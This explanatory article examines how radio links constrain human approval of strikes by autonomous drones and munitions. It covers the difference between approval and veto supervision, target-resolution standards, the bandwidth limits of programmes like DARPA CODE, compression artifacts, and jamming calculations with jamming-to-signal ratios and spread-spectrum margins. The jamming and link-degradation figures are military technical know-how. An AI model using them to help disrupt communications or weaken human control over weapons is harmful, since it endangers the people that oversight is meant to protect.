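# Communication links as a limit on human-supervised autonomous weapons

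## Why a weapon that asks permission needs a working link

Human-supervised autonomous weapons are drones, missiles and other armed machines whose software can search for and recognise a target, but which leave at least part of the decision to strike to a human operator. The operator may be a few kilometres behind the front or on another continent, and communicates with the weapon over a two-way radio, satellite or cable connection. The image link carries pictures and status reports from the weapon to the operator, and needs most of the capacity. The operator uses the command link to send the weapon short messages approving, refusing or aborting a strike.

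An enemy who cannot shoot down a human-supervised weapon can attack its link instead, by jamming it (overwhelming the receiver with interference), breaking into it or cutting it. This works well against most drones in service. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes the link as the critical weakness of today's unmanned systems, which need it to fly, navigate, identify targets and fire. When electronic warfare, terrain or distance severs the link, most of them crash or wander off course.

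Better onboard software can take over much of this work. A drone that navigates by itself does not crash when it loses its radio link. But if a person must approve each target the drone finds, the drone still has to send a request over the link and wait for an answer to come back.

### One engagement from search to assessment

A loitering munition is a small drone with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds a target to dive on. Suppose an operator sends one to find a mobile air-defence launcher, and its software blocks any attack until the operator approves the target.

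During the search, the munition and its operator need to exchange little data. The munition sends its position, remaining battery and sensor status over the image link, and the operator may send a new search area over the command link. If these messages stop, a munition that can navigate on its own keeps searching, but the operator no longer knows where it is and cannot move it away from a place such as a village that friendly troops have just entered.

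The weapon's onboard software compares what the camera or radar picks up with the target types in its memory and marks one object as a probable launcher. This step does not use the link, so jamming the link does not prevent detection.

To request approval, the munition then sends the operator a picture of the object over the image link, with a location, a time and the software's label. This is usually the largest message of the engagement. If it does not arrive, the operator has nothing to decide on and cannot tell whether the munition has found a launcher or is still searching. A partial failure may do more harm than a complete one, because if only the label and coordinates get through, the operator can still approve the strike without seeing the target, relying on the software's classification.

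The operator studies the picture to judge whether the object is a launcher, a fuel truck or a decoy, and who is standing next to it. The operator needs the link for this only if the picture leaves a doubt. A second look then requires sending an order over the command link and receiving another picture over the image link, and the launcher may drive off in the meantime.

The operator's answer goes back over the command link as a very short message containing a yes or no, the target it refers to, and a code to prove that the message is genuine. If either an approval or a refusal is lost, the munition does not strike, so losing a refusal only causes delay. The munition cannot tell whether the operator is still deciding or a jammer has blocked the answer, so its fallback behaviour (what it is programmed to do when the link fails) has to cover both cases.

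After the operator approves a strike, the munition dives. Terminal guidance, onboard software that steers the last stretch to a target already chosen, can complete the attack without further input. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition whose earlier versions could already pursue a selected target after losing the data connection. But the operator still needs the link during the dive to abort the strike. If an ambulance pulls up beside the targeted launcher, the operator can call off the strike only if the image is recent enough to show the ambulance and the command link is working.

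The last step is assessment. The munition has destroyed itself, so the evidence is its final video frames before impact or the view from another aircraft. If those pictures do not arrive, the commander does not know whether the launcher still works, and may waste a second munition on a launcher that is already destroyed.

A strike that needs human approval depends on two transmissions. The munition must get a usable picture to the operator, and the operator's answer must get back to the munition. If these succeed with probabilities *p* and *q*, and failures in the two directions are independent, both succeed with probability *p* × *q*. When each is 90 per cent, the result is 81 per cent. In practice, the same hill, jammer or broken relay often affects both directions at once, which raises the probability towards the smaller of *p* and *q*, here 90 per cent. It cannot exceed that limit, however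 good the munition's own software is.

### A missing yes and a missing no

Only some supervised weapons wait for a human's permission to attack. The usual terms for this distinction come from the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which classifies weapons by who selects the target rather than by how sophisticated the software is.

The directive's glossary defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one intended to engage only "individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The software may find, track and identify candidates, bring them to the operator's attention, rank the selected targets, time the shot and home in, but the operator must make the selection. A specific target group has to be discrete, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks rather than every tank of a given model.

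Once switched on, an autonomous weapon can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". The directive defines operator-supervised autonomous weapons as a subset designed so that operators can intervene and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". This wording may change because, according to CSIS, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days.

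Outside the Pentagon, people more often describe human control of a weapon in terms of a loop. With a human in the loop, the weapon cannot strike until a person approves the target. With a human on the loop, the weapon can strike by itself, but a person watches and can stop it. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches the first to semi-autonomous weapons and the second to operator-supervised ones, and adds "human out of the loop" for weapons that nobody supervises after activation.

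The directive's categories match the loop terms usefully but loosely, especially where the link is concerned. The directive counts "fire and forget" missiles as semi-autonomous because an operator picks the target, although the missile needs no communication after launch. A human can therefore be in the loop without a live link. Partly because of this, Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, would drop the loop terms, which suggest a continuous oversight that even many ordinary weapons lack. Michael Horowitz worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive, and points out that the words "human in the loop" do not occur in it. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which a commander can exercise before launch. A weapon depends on a link when it finds its target after launch and a person is supposed to have a say about that target.

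From that point on, the two kinds of supervision fail in opposite ways.

| | Image link fails | Command link fails |
|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop, before approval | The operator has nothing to judge, and the weapon does not strike | The operator can judge, but the approval cannot arrive, and the weapon does not strike |
| Human on the loop | The weapon can strike, and the operator cannot see a reason to stop it | The weapon can strike, and the operator may see the mistake but cannot stop it |

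Some supervised weapons strike only if an operator approves, while others strike unless an operator objects. Jamming the link to a weapon that needs approval protects whatever it was about to hit, including any legitimate target, so the enemy has every reason to jam it. If the weapon needs no approval, jamming doesn't stop the strike but does prevent the operator from correcting an error, which most endangers people the software has wrongly picked out. A force that loses many strikes to jamming therefore has a strong military motive to stop requiring approval and rely on the operator's veto, and the added danger becomes apparent only when something goes wrong.

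The loitering munition's dependence on the link also changes within a single engagement. Once the operator has approved the strike and the munition begins its dive, it needs no further approval. From then until impact, the strike goes ahead unless an abort command gets through, as with a weapon that has a human on the loop.

The same machine can sometimes work either way. Just Security notes that Anduril, an American defence company, has marketed its Altius drones as having an operator "on the loop", yet in a 2023 interview its chief executive described an operator who must make the final call on each target. The Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that has defended US Navy ships since 1980, normally works under direct human control, but its operator can switch it to an automatic mode when more missiles arrive than a person can handle. Horowitz cites it as a case of human judgement over an autonomous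 weapon. Communication is easy in this case because the gun and the people it protects are on the same ship, but it is harder with a drone 100 kilometres behind enemy lines.

Proposals for new law do not always distinguish weapons that wait for a person's permission from weapons with a human "on the loop", who supervises and can intervene. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) reported that a bill introduced by three members of the US House of Representatives in July 2026 would require "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for intentionally lethal uses of autonomous or AI-enabled weapons other than missile defence. On an ordinary reading, a weapon with a human on the loop would satisfy "oversight", and a weapon that waits for permission would satisfy "approval" or "human-in-the-loop". A person can prevent a bad strike by either weapon while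 the link works, but if the link fails, only the weapon that waits still needs a person's approval to strike. The existing directive recognises this danger in general terms, listing jamming and degraded communications among the causes of weapon failure.

### Three levels of dependence

How much a weapon needs the link depends on which tasks its operator keeps. Weapons steered by hand need it most. The pilot of a first-person-view drone, a small aircraft flown using the picture from its nose camera, needs continuous video and must be able to respond at once. A delay of a second or two would hardly matter to someone studying a photograph, but it can make the drone impossible to fly into a moving vehicle. If the link breaks at any point in the flight, the mission usually ends. Steering by hand also requires a crew, which CSIS puts at three to six people for one such strike in Ukraine, including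 a pilot, someone to watch the sensor and electronic warfare feeds, a payload engineer and a commander who decides on the engagement.

At the second level, the machine flies itself and a person approves targets. *CODE* (Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment), a completed programme of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, aimed to bring existing unmanned aircraft to roughly this level. Most of those aircraft needed continuous control by a pilot and a sensor operator, supported by many analysts. Under CODE, a group of aircraft would assess their own condition and surroundings and send recommendations to one mission supervisor, who would approve or disapprove them. This communication is intermittent, so the link can drop out for ten minutes during the search without harm, provided it returns when an aircraft has a target for the supervisor to review.

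Terminal guidance further shortens the time a weapon needs a working link, because the link has to hold only until the operator's approval arrives. Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb, the June 2025 attack on airfields deep inside Russia, worked partly this way. According to Just Security, operators selected the final targets on their screens, and the drones had software that could adjust their flight and complete the attack after they lost the radio signal.

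The third level needs no live link. Before launch, a commander sets an engagement envelope, which limits the weapon to certain types of target, an area, a time and any other conditions. Israel's Harpy, a drone from the early 1990s that finds and destroys enemy radars by itself, is an old example. Horowitz describes a possible newer one, an air-to-air missile that switches on its seeker after launch, uses a computer vision algorithm to find an aircraft and attacks it. No one could overrule the missile. A further step would be an uncrewed aircraft with orders to shoot down enemy bombers in a given war zone. In both cases, a commander has authorised the use of force and answers for it. The Congressional Research Service says the expected military benefit of such weapons is that they can operate where communications are poor or absent.

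Jamming communications cannot stop a weapon that operates without a link. But a person must then approve a class of targets and an area minutes or hours in advance, without judging the specific object the weapon hits. This still gives the person real control if the area contains only warships on open sea, but much less if it includes a road that refugees also use.

It can be hard for outside observers to tell how autonomously a weapon was operating. A 2021 report to the UN Security Council on the war in Libya, cited by Just Security, described Turkish Kargu-2 drones attacking convoys and retreating troops without a data connection to their operators. Some analysts concluded that the drones had chosen their own targets, which the manufacturer disputes. The missing connection is consistent with an autonomous weapon, but also with a drone that continued towards a target someone had selected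 earlier. There is similar doubt about Russia's V2U, which can reportedly perceive, select and attack targets without an operator. CSIS considers it the closest any drone has come to full onboard autonomy, but maintains that nobody has yet fielded a fully autonomous one.

### What autonomy saves, and what it cannot

Autonomy seems to solve the communications problem, and the US Army was making that case several years ago. Breaking Defense's *Army robotics official* (2022) quotes Ted Maciuba, then deputy director of robotics requirements at Army Futures Command, telling an audience at the Eurosatory arms fair in Paris, "The more autonomy you have, the less communications you need." At the time, soldiers steered most of the Army's ground robots remotely, and limited bandwidth made it hard for them to handle several at once. Maciuba expected a move towards autonomy over the following four to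 five years. Robots would process their sensor data on board instead of sending it all back, and nobody would have to direct each movement.

Autonomy does reduce the bandwidth needed for steering, since a robot that finds its own way round a ditch does not need to stream images of the ditch to a soldier. But under the plan described in the same interview, robots still had to report anything "militarily interesting". They would send it in a short burst, and software would mark the spot with thumbnail pictures on a map of the battlefield. Maciuba described the result as a synthetic view, chosen because "we cannot afford the bandwidth to build a real-world view". The plan kept the pictures, though small, because people still had to see what the robots had found.

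A supervised weapon's link mainly carries a steady stream of data for steering and monitoring, which autonomy can shrink almost to nothing, and the imagery a person uses to judge targets. If *n* weapons each make *r* requests an hour, and each request carries *b* bits of imagery, the imagery takes up *n* × *r* × *b* bits an hour. Autonomy alone does not lower *b*, which depends on how much a person has to see. It also tends to raise *n*, because the appeal of systems like CODE is that one supervisor can direct many aircraft. The total may still be far less than the traffic needed to fly each aircraft by video, but it does not approach zero, and it peaks when several weapons find targets at the same time.

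Software could also cut *b* by sending less of what the camera sees. At the extreme, the weapon transmits only a symbol for the target, such as a tank, and its position. That may be enough for a platoon that wants to know what lies over the next hill, which was Maciuba's concern. An operator approving an attack needs more, because the operator is there partly to catch the software's mistakes. If the software mistakes a school bus for an armoured vehicle, it will send the symbol for an armoured vehicle, and an operator who sees only the symbol cannot notice the error.

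## How much of the target a person must see, and how much data that takes

An operator can catch the software's mistakes only if the picture is detailed enough to show them. A blurred shape may be enough to tell a truck from a tree, but not a rifle from a shovel. Military engineers have measured how much detail people need for such distinctions since the 1950s, mainly to compare cameras and night sights. Their results also give a rough idea of how much data a weapon must send before a person can judge its target.

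### The Johnson criteria

In 1958 John Johnson, who worked on night vision equipment for the US Army, wanted to predict whether a soldier looking through a given device could make out a target. He compared real targets with patterns of black and white bars. When observers could barely recognise a tank through the device, he found the finest bars they could make out under the same conditions and counted how many pairs would fit across the tank. Engineers call each pair, one dark bar and one light, a cycle.

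*History and Evolution of the Johnson Criteria* (Sjaardema, Smith and Birch, 2015) lists the thresholds Johnson found. A digital camera needs at least two pixels for each cycle, one for the dark bar and one for the light, and the last column is calculated from that minimum.

| Task | What the observer can say | Cycles across the target | Pixels across the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Something of military interest is there | 1.0 ± 0.25 | 2 |
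| Orientation | Which way it is facing | 1.4 ± 0.35 | 3 |
| Recognition | Its class, such as a tank or a jeep | 4.0 ± 0.8 | 8 |
| Identification | Which member of the class it is | 6.4 ± 1.5 | 13 |

At each threshold, a group of observers succeeded half the time. *Target detection cycle criteria when using the Targeting Task Performance Metric* explains that the usual definition also gives them unlimited time. An operator whose target is about to drive away has less time. A 50 per cent standard is fine for ranking night sights, but an operator who approved strikes on pictures of that quality would misidentify half the targets.

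Johnson and a colleague, Lawson, published a formula in 1974 that shows what a higher standard costs. If *N* is the number of cycles the picture provides and *N*₅₀ is the threshold for a task, the probability of success is

*P* = *x*ᴱ / (1 + *x*ᴱ), where *x* = *N*/*N*₅₀ and *E* = 2.7 + 0.7*x*.

When *N* equals *N*₅₀, *x* is 1 and *P* is one half. Raising *P* to 90 per cent takes about 1.75 times as many cycles, so identification needs 22 pixels across the target instead of 13. Because a picture has two dimensions, the total number of pixels roughly triples, and for 95 per cent it quadruples.

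Johnson knew that his numbers would shift with the viewing angle and the equipment. At first nobody expected engineers outside his branch to use them, but they spread, and later researchers found how much they could shift. In experiments that Sjaardema and colleagues summarise, the threshold for detection rose from half a cycle in a plain scene to 2.5 cycles in a cluttered one. The share of aircraft that observers identified correctly varied by as much as 60 per cent with the angle of view. Tanks became harder to tell apart when researchers removed identifying features such as fuel drums and raised radars. Individual scores also varied, from 50 to 97 per cent in a 1969 test with letters and numbers, and the models still predict a group's average much better than any one operator's performance.

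In its ACQUIRE model, the US Army revised the thresholds around 1990 to 0.75 cycles for detection, 3 for recognition and 6 for identification, and began to account for the target's width as well as its height. Vollmerhausen and Jacobs (2004), in *New metric for predicting target acquisition performance*, called the Johnson criteria "fundamentally flawed". Johnson counted only the finest detail an observer could make out, and ignored how clearly the coarser detail stood out. Their replacement, the targeting task performance (TTP) metric, adds up the visible contrast at every scale from coarse to fine. It works better for compressed pictures, because they can keep all their pixels but lose the faint contrasts between them.

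### Why people are harder than vehicles

For decades, the standard target in NATO's calculations was a tank seen from the front. Adomeit (2012), in *Infrared detection, recognition and identification of handheld objects*, considered this out of date because soldiers now often need to know whether a person is an enemy, and one clue is what the person is carrying. Adomeit used an infrared camera to film someone holding each of 13 objects in front of the chest at four distances. Seventeen observers then tried to pick the right object from the list of 13, with no time limit.

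They needed about 2.5 cycles to see that the person was holding something, 3.5 to tell what sort of weapon it was or whether it was civilian equipment, and 5 to name it, for example as an AK-47 or a shovel. The counts for the last two tasks are lower than Johnson's for vehicles, but they have to fit into 24 centimetres. Naming the object takes one pixel for every 2.4 centimetres, while identifying a vehicle 2.3 metres high takes only one every 18 centimetres by Johnson's standard. A picture of the same patch of ground therefore needs about 56 times as many pixels for the person as for the vehicle. Adomeit calls the values preliminary, since the test covered only one way of holding each object, but even after a large correction the person would need far more pixels than the vehicle.

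An operator cannot tell whether a person is a fighter just by checking for a weapon, because a shopkeeper may carry a rifle to guard his door and a fighter may have put his down a minute ago. The operator also has to consider the person's clothing, surroundings and behaviour.

Boettcher, Leonard and colleagues (2010), in *New Target Acquisition Task for Contemporary Operating Environments*, tested something closer to this at the US Army's night vision laboratory. Seven actors played nine kinds of people: three kinds of friendly soldier, three kinds of insurgent or militia fighter, a local inhabitant, a labourer and a reporter. Many of the props had similar outlines, such as a fighter's rocket launcher carried on the shoulder, a labourer's stack of pipes and a reporter's camera. Each actor walked round a small square, so a ten-second clip showed him from every side. The observers, most of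 them serving military personnel, first had to score 95 per cent in a qualifying test. The researchers then blurred the pictures by different amounts to find out how much detail the observers needed to choose correctly from the nine options about half the time.

With daytime video, the thresholds on the TTP scale ranged from 11 to 17, depending on whether the camera used visible light or one of several infrared bands. With daytime stills, which the researchers tested in two of the infrared bands, the thresholds were 52 and 63. Viewers therefore needed four to five times as much detail in a still as in a clip from the same camera, or about 15 to 22 times as many pixels. At night, they needed only two to four times as much detail in a still.

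Movement probably explains only part of this. The clip showed all four sides of the actor, while each still showed only the front or the left side, so a few small stills from different angles might give an operator some of the same benefit. But other evidence also suggests that movement helps. Engineers using the ACQUIRE model have traditionally set the threshold for a moving target at two thirds of the threshold for a stationary one.

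Even this experiment was easier than a real decision. Each picture showed one person standing on a grass field, and the observers knew he was one of nine types they had studied. An operator looking at a street has no such list, and may need to watch for several minutes to see whether men unloading a truck are moving ammunition or vegetables.

### What fits through 50 kilobits per second

A 640 by 480 greyscale image, a common size for thermal cameras, has 307,200 pixels and takes up 307 kilobytes (kB) at eight bits, or one byte, per pixel. The time needed to send it depends on the link. DARPA's CODE programme is a useful example because its planners assumed from the start that the link would be poor.

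In *Army of None*, the defence analyst Paul Scharre (2018) reports that DARPA, in its technical specifications for CODE, warned developers to count on no more than 50 kilobits per second for the link back to the commander, about the speed of a 1990s dial-up modem. He told Atherton, a reporter for the defence news site C4ISRNET, that such a link could carry a snapshot "maybe every other second".

The link carries 100 kilobits, or 12.5 kB, in two seconds. The 307 kB picture has to shrink by a factor of about 25 to fit, which leaves roughly a third of a bit per pixel. Ordinary compression can do this, but it causes some blurring and blockiness.

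The aircraft also have to share the link. DARPA's *Establishing the CODE for Unmanned Aircraft to Fly as Collaborative Teams* (2015) envisaged one person commanding six or more aircraft. With six, each can send a picture every 12 seconds, and with ten, every 20 seconds. DARPA (2018) ran tests with 30 real and simulated aircraft, with communications cut for long periods. With that many sharing the link, each could send a picture once a minute. These intervals are best cases, because position reports, encryption and error correction also take up capacity, and jamming can push the data rate well below 50 kilobits per second.

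Scharre nevertheless argues that approving targets takes "not much" bandwidth. People are very good at recognising objects in poor pictures, and even an untrained person can pick out trucks or military vehicles in a fuzzy snapshot of 10 to 20 kB. The Johnson criteria support this. If each pixel covers 10 centimetres of ground, a 640 by 480 picture shows an area of 64 by 48 metres, and a vehicle 2.3 metres high is 23 pixels tall, just above the 22 pixels needed for 90 per cent identification. Compression will reduce this margin somewhat. If thirty such pictures arrived every minute, the supervisor would probably fall behind before the link reached its capacity.

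But Scharre's example is about vehicles. A picture that shows what people in the same area are holding, at Adomeit's 2.4 centimetres per pixel, needs more than 17 times as many pixels and takes about 35 seconds to send with the same compression. At that resolution, the observer names the object correctly only half the time. If the 1974 formula applies to handheld objects too, a picture detailed enough for a 90 per cent success rate would take about a minute and three quarters to send, and the people in it may have moved on by then.

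A typical full-frame video stream runs at 8 megabits per second, a rate that engineers have used as a baseline for military ground robots. That is 160 times the capacity of CODE's link. At the link's 50 kilobits per second, a ten-second clip would take nearly 27 minutes to send. The operator of a weapon on such a link would therefore normally have to rely on still images, although Boettcher's observers needed much less detail when they could watch a person move.

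### Ways to send less

Cropping the image is the simplest way to save capacity. At 10 centimetres per pixel, a square of 64 by 64 pixels can hold a whole vehicle. Uncompressed, it is 4 kB and takes two thirds of a second to send over CODE's link. DARPA seems to have had something like this in mind when it asked developers, in instructions that Scharre quotes, for a "concise but comprehensive targeting chipset" (a chip is a small cut-out picture of the target), so that the commander could exercise the "appropriate levels of human judgment" that Pentagon policy requires.

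A 2016 demonstration video of CODE's control screen shows how an operator might use such a picture. The operator orders one group of aircraft to search a box on the map and destroy any anti-aircraft weapons there. As the aircraft find possible targets, the operator confirms what each one is. A few seconds later, a tone signals a plan to strike what the software has classified, with 90 per cent confidence, as an SA-12 air-defence missile system. The screen shows a photograph and a small diagram of the expected damage, with a hospital just outside the affected area, and the operator approves the plan by clicking "Yes".

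The hospital's location need not cross the link. The operator's own computer can store maps, building plans and lists of protected sites, and display them around a small picture of the target. This gives the operator a lot of context without sending more data over the link. But a map cannot show that a family has taken shelter in an empty warehouse since the last survey. Information about recent changes has to come from the weapon's camera.

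The smallest message is a line of text, which the US Army tried in August and September 2020 during Project Convergence, an exercise at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona. Two small robots advanced on a mock town. One stayed back to relay communications while the other went in, recognised "enemy" troops with its onboard software and opened fire once a person had approved. It then recognised a tank beyond the range of its own weapons, sent the details over the network and called in artillery after another human approval.

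Brigadier General Ross Coffman, who directed the exercise, wanted the robots to report what they had seen, how many, where, and what it was doing in a message as short as a tweet. At 50 kilobits per second, 280 characters take less than a twentieth of a second to send, and about 45 such messages contain as much data as one CODE snapshot. The short reports saved data during the search, but before anyone opened fire, Coffman said, there was "always a human that is looking at the sensor image".

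The results suggest why the Army kept the image. Government Executive's *Inside the Army’s Fearless, Messy, Networked Warfare Experiment* quotes Coffman calling the target recognition software "brittle" and in need of more training, especially for use on the move over rough ground. A network link also dropped briefly while one drone was passing targeting data to another, leaving it unclear whether the second drone had released its glide bomb, and the target survived. The test did not include jamming, but Breaking Defense's *DARPA’s Hypersonic OpFires Aims For Army 1,000-Mile Missile* reported that it took a "heroic effort" to get the network working at all, and that the Army planned to add electronic attack the following year.

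Semantic compression, a middle option between a text message and full video, sends the important parts of each frame and drops the rest. Romaniak and Levus (2026), in *Adaptive software architecture for managing autonomous robotic logistics in contested environments*, tested this for unarmed supply robots in a simulation at Lviv Polytechnic in Ukraine. Their system prioritizes regions of interest, such as obstacles, over the static background. It also stores commands on the robot for use during short interruptions, and lets the robot do more of the driving as the connection gets worse. They compared it with a system that always sent full frames at a fixed rate.

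On a simulated 1-megabit-per-second link with a two-second delay, the new system cut average demand for video from 8.0 to 0.4 megabits per second. The usability of the picture rose from 1.0, with freezes and visible errors, to 3.5 on a five-point scale. In a separate scenario with interruptions and heavy losses like those from electronic warfare, the share of commands that were lost or arrived too late fell from 45 to 8 per cent, and the time to regain control fell from between three and five seconds to less than one. On a good link, the new system was slightly worse than the old one because processing the video added 30 milliseconds of delay.

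The twentyfold saving is real, but it was measured against a weak baseline. The old system kept trying to send 8 megabits through a 1-megabit link, so it was bound to freeze. Romaniak and Levus did not compare their system with one that lowers picture quality when the connection gets worse, as an ordinary video call does. They also tested all the parts of their system together, so nobody can tell how much of the drop in lost commands came from storing commands and how much from letting the robot drive itself. They acknowledge that the simulator does not reproduce the bursts of interference found on real radio links.

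Two other points matter more for a weapon that needs approval. First, even 0.4 megabits per second is eight times what CODE's planners allowed for, so a ten-second clip at that rate would take 80 seconds to send over CODE's link. Second, the usability score measures how well an operator can follow the video, not whether the operator could tell a labourer with pipes from a fighter with a rocket launcher.

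### What the operator no longer sees

Software that sends only the important parts of a picture must first identify them. Romaniak and Levus used a simplified method for this. A better one would make fewer mistakes, but any such method treats unrecognised objects as background. For a supply robot, the worst result may be a collision with an unusual obstacle. For a weapon, it may be a picture cropped tightly around a man with a tube on his shoulder, leaving out the person he is filming. The cropped picture is sharp and looks complete, so the operator would have no reason to ask what was next to the man.

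Sending a rough view of the whole scene along with the crop would help. A 320 by 240 overview, compressed as heavily as the CODE snapshot, takes about 3 kB of the 12.5 kB available. That leaves more than 9 kB for a close-up of 200 by 200 pixels, which gets almost six times as many bits per pixel as the original snapshot. The overview is too coarse to show what anyone is holding, but it can show other people or vehicles nearby, and the operator can ask for a closer look at them. DARPA's plan for CODE also let the supervisor ask for a closer look.

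Compression also damages the pixels that get through. JPEG, the most common format for photographs, divides a picture into small blocks and stores each one approximately, which can leave false edges and shift colours. A person usually notices that such a picture is poor, but software may mistake the damage for something real. *Seeing the Evidence, Missing the Answer* (2026) describes tests in which an AI model that can interpret images judged optical illusions using tools that measure colour. JPEG compression changed the measured colour of areas that were originally identical, and the model could take the difference as real. Grey fringes where two colours met led it to report boundary lines that were not there. Optical illusions depend on tiny differences, so military pictures may cause fewer such errors. A force that uses AI at the operator's end to double-check the weapon's classification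 should still test that AI on compressed pictures, the kind it will receive.

Learned compression carries a different risk, because it can add convincing details that were not in the original picture. The sender transmits only a brief description, and a neural network at the other end, trained on a very large number of pictures, fills in the rest with what such pictures usually contain. At very low data rates, according to *Lossy Compression, Realism, and Coordination* (2026), the result is plausible and similar in meaning to the original "but may differ in fine details". *Advances in Diffusion-Based Generative Compression* (2026), a review of one family of these methods, warns that the output can look "perfectly realistic yet differ substantially from the original".

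The review covers methods that use 0.01 bits per pixel or less. At 0.01 bits per pixel, a 640 by 480 picture fits into 384 bytes and crosses CODE's link in about 0.06 seconds. The pictures look highly realistic but score markedly worse than JPEG on a standard measure of how closely each pixel matches the original.

Invented details matter more in an image used to decide on a strike than in a holiday photograph, because the decision often depends on fine details. If the description sent over the link is only "man with long object on shoulder", the network has to draw a particular object, and if it was trained mainly on pictures of soldiers, it could well draw a rocket launcher. Nothing in the reconstructed image would show the operator that the launcher was a guess. In a badly compressed JPEG, the operator would see a smear and might refuse the strike or ask for another picture.

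Ordinary compression is enough for CODE's budget of a third of a bit per pixel, which is more than 30 times the rate at which these extreme methods work. The extreme methods become more tempting as the data rate falls or more weapons share the link. A force that wants to use learned compression could limit it to the background and send the target with ordinary compression, or mark the reconstructed areas on the operator's screen.

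The system could also let the operator point at any part of the picture and ask for the original pixels. At 2.4 centimetres per pixel, a patch of 64 by 64 pixels covers a square about 1.5 metres wide, enough for a person's upper body and whatever is in their hands. Sending it uncompressed takes two thirds of a second. The operator, rather than the software, then chooses what to look at. But each request, like any second look, needs the link to work in both directions.

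## How jamming reduces what the link can carry

Jamming works because a radio receiver picks up every signal on its frequency, including interference. It usually weakens a link gradually. As the interference grows, the receiver can decode less data per second, so the link loses video long before it loses short commands.

### Received power and distance

A radio signal weakens as it spreads. If a transmitter of power *P* radiates equally in all directions, its power at distance *d* is spread over a sphere with an area of 4π*d*², so each square metre of receiving antenna collects *P*/(4π*d*²). Doubling the distance cuts the received power to a quarter. This rule holds in free space, which approximately describes the path between a drone and a mast with a clear view of it. Near the ground, reflections partly cancel the direct signal. In the formula for ground radios used in *Jamming Efficacy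 of Communications Links* (Warrington, 2022), each doubling of distance cuts the received power to a sixteenth.

What matters to the receiver is the jamming-to-signal ratio (J/S), the power of the interference divided by the power of the wanted signal. In free space, with equal antennas, it is

J/S = (*P*ⱼ / *P*ₜ) × (*d*ₜ / *d*ⱼ)²,

where *P*ⱼ and *d*ⱼ are the jammer's power and its distance from the receiver, and *P*ₜ and *d*ₜ are the same for the transmitter.

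Suppose a 1-watt transmitter is 10 kilometres from the receiver and a 10-watt jammer is 5 kilometres from it. The jammer is ten times as powerful and half as far away, so J/S is 10 × 4 = 40. Engineers usually give such ratios in decibels (dB), ten times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio, so that they can add gains and losses instead of multiplying them. A ratio of 10 is 10 dB, 100 is 20 dB, and 40 is 16 dB.

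A transmitter can overcome a stronger jammer by moving closer to the receiver. Warrington's "parity distance" is the distance between transmitter and receiver at which both signals arrive with equal strength. In this example it is 1.6 kilometres, and a transmitter any nearer would "burn through" the jamming. Warrington's own example has two ground radios 3 kilometres apart and a jammer 4 kilometres from one of them. The parity distance is 2.5 kilometres, and it shrinks to 1.9 kilometres if the jammer moves a kilometre closer. A jamming crew that checks only its own signal strength may report that it has cut a link that still works.

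### From signal strength to data rate

In 1948 the mathematician Claude Shannon showed that every channel has a capacity, measured in bits per second. As IEEE's *Channel capacity* puts the result, reliable communication is possible at any rate below the capacity and impossible at any rate above it. For a band of width *B*, with signal power *S* and noise power *N*, the capacity is

*C* = *B* log₂(1 + *S*/*N*).

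A derivation from the University of St Andrews shows where Shannon's formula comes from. A receiver can take at most 2*B* independent measurements of the signal each second. Noise blurs each measurement, so the receiver can tell apart only about √(1 + *S*/*N*) levels. The base-2 logarithm of that number is the number of bits in one measurement, and multiplying it by 2*B* gives the formula.

If the jammer fills the band with random noise, *S*/*N* is close to the inverse of J/S, here 1/40. In a band 10 megahertz (MHz) wide, the capacity is 10 million × log₂(1.025), or about 360 kilobits per second. Without the jammer, the only noise would be the faint noise from the receiver's own electronics. At 2 gigahertz (GHz), with simple antennas and an ideal receiver, the capacity would be about 52 megabits per second, so the 10-watt jammer removes more than 99 per cent of it.

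Video at 4 megabits per second needs 11 times the capacity that remains under jamming, and no error-correcting code can make up the difference. The operator would have to compress the video far more heavily, use a wider band or improve the ratio of signal to noise and jamming.

When J/S is large, the formula simplifies to roughly *C* = 1.44 × *B* / (J/S), so doubling the jammer's power halves the capacity. The capacity never reaches zero, so a very short message can still get through when jamming makes sending pictures impractical.

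### Trading speed for protection

Shannon's formula gives the limit but not a way to approach it. Military radios commonly use spread spectrum, which sends a slow message over a much wider band than it needs. In the direct-sequence version, the transmitter multiplies each bit by a fast pseudo-random code. The receiver multiplies the incoming signal by the same code, which returns the message to a narrow band. The jamming does not match the code, so this multiplication spreads it across the whole band, and a filter removes most of it.

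The resulting protection, called the processing gain, equals the bandwidth divided by the data rate. *EP for Communications*, a US Air Force Academy course reading, gives the example of a jammer 20 dB stronger than the signal. With a processing gain of 30 dB, the signal ends up 10 dB stronger than the remaining interference.

In *UAV Data-Links*, a 1999 lecture for a NATO course, Rochus, an engineer at DaimlerChrysler Aerospace, states that a margin of about 10 dB is enough for error-free reception with standard methods. The radio in the example must overcome a jamming-to-signal ratio of 16 dB and keep that 10 dB margin, so it needs a processing gain of 26 dB, a factor of about 400. Dividing the 10 MHz band by 400 leaves about 25 kilobits per second. Better error-correcting codes could close part of the gap between this rate and the Shannon limit of 360 kilobits per second.

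At that rate, a 200-bit approval takes 8 milliseconds. The 12.5 kB snapshot that CODE's link could carry in two seconds takes four seconds. To give 4-megabit video the same protection, the radio would have to spread it over 1.6 GHz. But by Rochus's rule of thumb, a radio can use a band no wider than about 3 per cent of its operating frequency, or 450 MHz at 15 GHz.

Moving the jammer changes all these figures. The table keeps the transmitter at 10 kilometres and the band at 10 MHz.

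| Distance from jammer to receiver | J/S | Shannon limit (kbit/s) | Spread signal with 10 dB margin (kbit/s) | Time for 200-bit command | Time for 12.5 kB picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 km | 2.5 (4 dB) | 4,900 | 400 | 0.5 ms | 0.25 s |
| 10 km | 10 (10 dB) | 1,400 | 100 | 2 ms | 1 s |
| 5 km | 40 (16 dB) | 360 | 25 | 8 ms | 4 s |
| 2.5 km | 160 (22 dB) | 90 | 6.25 | 32 ms | 16 s |
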